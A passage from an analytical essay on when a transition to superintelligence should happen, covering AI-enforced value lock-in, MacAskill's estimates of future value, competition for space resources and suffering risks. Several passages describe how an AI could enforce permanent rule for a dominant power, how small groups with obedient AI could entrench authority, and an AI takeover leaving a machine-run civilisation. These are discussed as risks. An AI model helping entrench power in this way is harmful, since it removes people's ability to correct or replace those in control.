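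Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that institutions run by AGI could keep the same goals indefinitely. In MacAskill's retelling, a dominant power could make a constitution permanent in four steps.

1. It trains an AI that understands the constitution and has enforcing it as its goal.
2. It gives that AI authority over the army and police, whose machines obey the constitution and stop anyone from building machines that do not.
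3. It stores copies of the AI in many places.
4. As the working AIs learn and change, it reloads the original to check that their goals are still the same.

Copying can give strong protection, even over very long periods. Suppose each of ten copies has an independent 1% chance of failing in any century, and the survivors then replace the lost ones. The chance that all ten fail in the same century is one in 10^20, and the chance of this happening at any point in a billion years is about one in ten trillion. In practice the failures would not be independent, since a war or a flaw in the shared design could affect every copy at once.

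Leaders might also stay in power personally. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. If people can design their successors, a dictator could also have citizens designed to be loyal and would not need to spy on them. MacAskill worries about designing successors even without a dictator. Moral views may improve partly because new generations replace old ones, as the physicist Max Planck suggested about science. If parents and companies choose the values of the minds they create, they could end moral progress by accident.

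A ruler would not need all these tools at the start. Someone who could hold power securely for 10 years might use that time to secure the next 20, and then the next 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If he is right, delaying superintelligence might not delay lock-in. Governments that still had loyal AI police and soldiers under a ban could settle whose values prevail long before 2326.

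If the transition to advanced machine intelligence locks in values, its date largely determines whose values those are. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists concentrated power and value lock-in among the challenges of a period in which a century of technological progress might happen in a decade. People would have little time to change their minds during such a decade, so they would mostly act on the values they held when it began.

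The case for lock-in has weak points. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, a blogger who thinks AI could produce societies that stay stable for billions of years calls his own main discussion of the idea "pretty hand-wavy". The four steps also assume that someone can give an AI a complicated goal and check that it has it, which nobody can do reliably today. Much the same skill would make the transition safe, so alignment research lowers launch risk but also helps whoever is in charge make their values permanent.

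MacAskill does not treat lock-in as certain. He expects this century to remove about a third of the variance in how valuable the future will be, mostly through events other than extinction or an AI takeover.

### How far a surviving civilisation could fall short

In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) roughly estimates that humanity has more than an 80% chance of surviving this century, but he expects a surviving civilisation to achieve less than 10% of the value of the best feasible future, which he defines as the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. If the figures were exactly 80% and 10%, the expected value of the future would be 8% of the best feasible value. Removing every threat to survival would raise this to 10%, while making every surviving future as good as the best feasible one would raise it to 80%, a gain 36 times as large.

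The 10% is so low partly because MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who wrote two of the essays with him, think only a narrow range of possible futures comes close to the best. In one of their arguments, a future's value is the product of several factors. If there are ten, such as freedom, fairness and the treatment of digital minds, and each reaches 80% of its best level, the future is worth only about 11% as much as the best one. A world free of today's obvious evils could therefore seem like utopia to us and still miss most of the possible value. They also doubt that future people would work out what is best and then aim for it.

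Nobody can test the 10% figure. Someone who thinks value reaches a ceiling once everybody lives well would choose a much higher one. The figure matters for timing because it limits how much better a later generation could do. The next table shows how good the later future must be to make up for 270 more years of background hazard, assuming that launch risk is the same in 2056 and 2326.

| Background hazard per year | Chance of surviving the extra 270 years | Value needed if a 2056 transition leads to 10% of the best | Value needed if it leads to 90% |
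|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 97% | 10.3% | 92.5% |
| 0.05% | 87% | 11.4% | More than 100% |
| 0.1% | 76% | 13.1% | More than 100% |

On MacAskill's figures, a modest improvement in values would justify waiting centuries, even if the wait were fairly dangerous. A modest decline would do as much harm as the improvement would do good. A drop in the value of a surviving future from 10% to 8% of the best possible future would cancel the whole benefit of cutting launch risk from 20% to zero.

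The survival column probably overstates the loss from waiting. MacAskill takes a point from Philip Trammell, that a world close to destruction is more likely to be badly coordinated, and so would probably have a worse future even if it survived. Suppose half of all possible societies are well run, with a 95% chance of surviving the wait and, if they survive, a future worth 20% of the best possible one. The other half have a 60% chance and a future worth 2%. Waiting then destroys 22.5% of these societies but only about 8% of the expected value.

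Human extinction might not leave this part of the universe empty, either. MacAskill thinks that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not build a civilisation on Earth. He also gives roughly even odds that aliens will eventually settle our region if nobody from Earth does. If these successors would do as well as humanity's descendants, preventing extinction is worth about 75% less than it first appears.

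An AI takeover would probably still leave a civilisation, run by the machines. It would be a catastrophe for the long-run future only if that civilisation were worse than a human one. Most people believe it would be, but that is a value judgement, just as preferring one human government over another is.

### Would a later generation choose better?

People may learn more about ethics if they have longer to think. MacAskill, a moral philosopher, said of the world after AGI on the 80,000 Hours podcast that he has "no clue what that good society looks like". A longer wait could also give a say to people in poor countries, who have almost no influence over AI today.

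History gives this view some support. If the transition had come in 1786, kings, slave owners and parliaments of rich men would have controlled it. Slavery was legal in most of the world, and hardly any women could vote. Anyone who is glad that nobody could make the values of 1786 permanent has a reason to wonder whether 2056 is also too early.

But people judge the past by the values they hold now, so almost any society would see its own history as progress. The trend has not been steady, either. Dictators replaced elected governments in Italy, Germany and Spain between the world wars, and factory farming spread in the same century in which most women gained the vote. MacAskill also describes rulers who set out to destroy rival beliefs. A crusade that began in 1209 killed about 200,000 Cathars, members of an unorthodox Christian sect in southern France, and by 1350 the sect had vanished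 from Europe. The last 270 years are only one example of broad improvement with terrible reversals, so they are weak evidence about the next 270.

A delay could let worse actors decide which values shape the future. A war between great powers might leave a military government in charge of the leading AI project, or a ban might drive careful companies out of the field and leave it to secret projects. The United States now leads in AI and has elections and independent courts, and nobody knows whether the leader in 2326 will have them. MacAskill notes that if American developers built advanced AI first and based lasting institutions on liberal ideas, the framers of the US Constitution would have succeeded in steering the distant future. Someone who values those ideas may not want to risk losing them during a long delay.

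This argument for haste assumes that liberal institutions would survive the transition. In Gultasli's interview *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, disputes this and warns that AI could change the foundations of democracy and sovereignty. Every past dictator has needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, but a small group with obedient AI would not. MacAskill thinks the people most likely to win a contest for this kind of power are also unusually likely to be sadistic or psychopathic. So a transition in 2056 might end the institutions that were the reason for hurrying.

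If a later generation's values are as likely to be 20% better as 20% worse, they give no reason to wait, and the decision depends on the ordinary dangers of waiting. Equal odds seem a fair starting assumption, although a wait planned around peace and broad participation should lead to better values than one that follows a collapse.

Ord and MacAskill have proposed a way to learn more without necessarily postponing superintelligence. In a "long reflection", humanity would first make itself safe from extinction and then work out what kind of future is best before doing anything irreversible, such as settling other galaxies. Waiting ten thousand years would put only about one in 500,000 of the reachable galaxies out of range. Good advice from AI might make the reflection much shorter, and *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a forum post on space governance, suggests that aligned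 superintelligence could help people "speed-run" it. MacAskill now prefers the broader term "viatopia" for any state from which society can guide itself to a near-best outcome. In such a state, existential risk is low and many moral views and possible futures are still open.

Getting everyone to wait is difficult. An authority strong enough to stop every group from settling space could also impose its own values, while a weaker one would let the least patient groups settle first.

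### First claims to space

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson begins with how a country might pull ahead before leaving Earth. He also argues that an early lead in space could last. Very little of the Sun's energy reaches Earth, so a country that dominated the Solar System would dominate the economy.

When two economies both grow by the same percentage each year, the ratio between them stays constant. If machines can build more machines, growth may instead speed up as an economy gets bigger. Davidson illustrates this with

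Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − c × Y₀ × t),

where Y₀ is starting output and c is a constant. Suppose one bloc starts with 60% of world output and a rival with 40%, and they do not trade. By the time the leader has grown tenfold, its rival has grown only 2.5-fold, and the leader's share has risen to 86%.

Countries that trade freely grow together, so one country could outgrow the rest only if it had more than half of world output. The United States has about a quarter. But Britain's share grew eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Davidson thinks a comparable rise could take the United States to about 70%. He gives more weight to the objection that rivals would copy the leader's technology. He concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a large, well-coordinated effort to keep its discoveries to itself.

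Copying helps a latecomer less if the leader has already taken the resources. If two groups' solar collectors double every D years and one group starts d years earlier, the earlier group has 2^(d ÷ D) times as many as the other while both keep doubling. With one doubling a year, a five-year lead means 32 times as many collectors. The latecomer would normally catch up after the leader ran out of room, but by then the leader may hold the best orbits and asteroids.

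*3 stages of competition for the long term future* applies this reasoning to a Dyson swarm. In its rough model, a group multiplies its solar collectors about 80-fold in four years, so a rival who responded to a $500 million project four years late would have to invest $40 billion to catch up. The leader could also build closer to the Sun and block the light reaching its rivals' collectors.

Commenters objected that rivals with the same technology were unlikely to wait a year before starting, that most of the equipment does not exist yet, and that someone might win the contest on Earth before space mattered. The author gives only about a 20% chance that anyone could hide such a project, and doubts it could stay hidden for long. These points make a surprise victory unlikely, but a country that was openly ahead would keep its advantage.

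Settling other stars could make an early advantage permanent. MacAskill suggests that star systems may be much easier to defend than to attack. If so, under a rule of "finders keepers", the groups that were strongest when settlement began would keep nearly everything. Auctioning the star systems would instead favour whoever was richest at the time. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that a completed Dyson swarm could launch probes to every reachable galaxy within hours, so even a short lead might become permanent.

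Defenders may not have such an advantage, though, because one fast, heavy probe could devastate a settlement. They might have to spread out so widely that no attack could destroy most of what they had.

Existing law does little to prevent a race for space. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty forbids countries to claim sovereignty over the Moon or other celestial bodies. It also bans weapons of mass destruction in orbit, but Monocle points out that it leaves other military activity in space legal. American law lets companies keep what they mine from asteroids, and according to *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, nothing forbids them from using it to build a Dyson swarm. Harvard's Belfer Center expects the first countries to reach places like the Moon's south pole to gain influence over who can use them later.

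Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* suggests delaying large-scale mining and settlement in space and restricting attempts to grab resources there. A treaty to do this would be easiest to agree before anyone knew who would win the race for those resources. The superpowers signed the Outer Space Treaty in 1967, two years before the first Moon landing, but the next treaty may come after the winner is clear. A Forethought podcast episode discusses why SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. The United States could then enforce almost any treaty but would have little reason to want one.

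Enforcement would also depend on what people were trying to stop. Inspectors could probably find a half-built Dyson swarm, but one small probe might be enough to claim a distant star. MacAskill thinks AI could eventually help, if countries could verify that all of one another's military and police machines obeyed the treaty. Such a treaty might last for ever, so it would need to include a way to amend it. A global convention for the intelligence explosion and a world government, both of which Forethought covered in papers published in January 2026, would face the same problem.

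The later superintelligence arrives, the more time governments have to agree on rules, but if ordinary robots start mining asteroids before then, one country would also have more time to make those rules irrelevant.

### If the future contains more suffering than happiness

A future can also be worse than no future at all. Risks of suffering on an astronomical scale are called s-risks. A cruel dictator who never died could cause such suffering deliberately. It could also come from indifference, for example if companies created vast numbers of digital workers that could feel pain and nobody cared.

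Whether settlement is good on balance depends partly on how much weight suffering gets. If a person gives suffering w times the weight of happiness, they will consider a future good only if it contains more than w units of happiness for each unit of suffering. In draft work, MacAskill estimates this weight at around four to ten. At a weight of four, the future is bad if suffering makes up more than a fifth of all happiness and suffering, and at ten, if it makes up more than an eleventh. A strict negative utilitarian gives happiness no weight, so they consider any settlement that contains suffering worse than none.

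If the expected value of expansion is negative, faster expansion does harm. In Ord's formula for a fixed end, moving history forward by a year then adds a year of a bad future. But people who expect a bad future still have more reason to improve it than to delay it. On a billion-year plateau, reducing the suffering in the settled future by 1% would do about 100,000 times as much good as delaying that future by a century.

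Factory farming is a strong example for the pessimists, because cheap production prevailed even though hardly anyone wanted animals to suffer. Space settlement could repeat this on a much larger scale before the victims had any advocates.

Optimists reply that many people want happiness for its own sake and very few want suffering, so a richer and more capable society should create much more happiness than suffering. It could also produce meat without animals and build machines that work without feeling pain. MacAskill expects bad outcomes to be less common than missed opportunities for good ones. He suspects that work on making good futures better usually deserves priority over work on s-risks, partly because s-risks are hard to reduce, but he is far from certain.

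Keeping humans on Earth might not prevent the suffering that pessimists expect, because machines or aliens might settle the same galaxies and treat sentient beings no better than humans would.

Both sides have a reason to learn more before expanding. Suppose a settled future is equally likely to be worth +100 or −80. Settling at once has an expected value of +10. If people could first discover which future they would get, and settled space only in the good case, the expected value would rise to +50. That gain disappears if the groups that expect to profit from settlement would go ahead either way.
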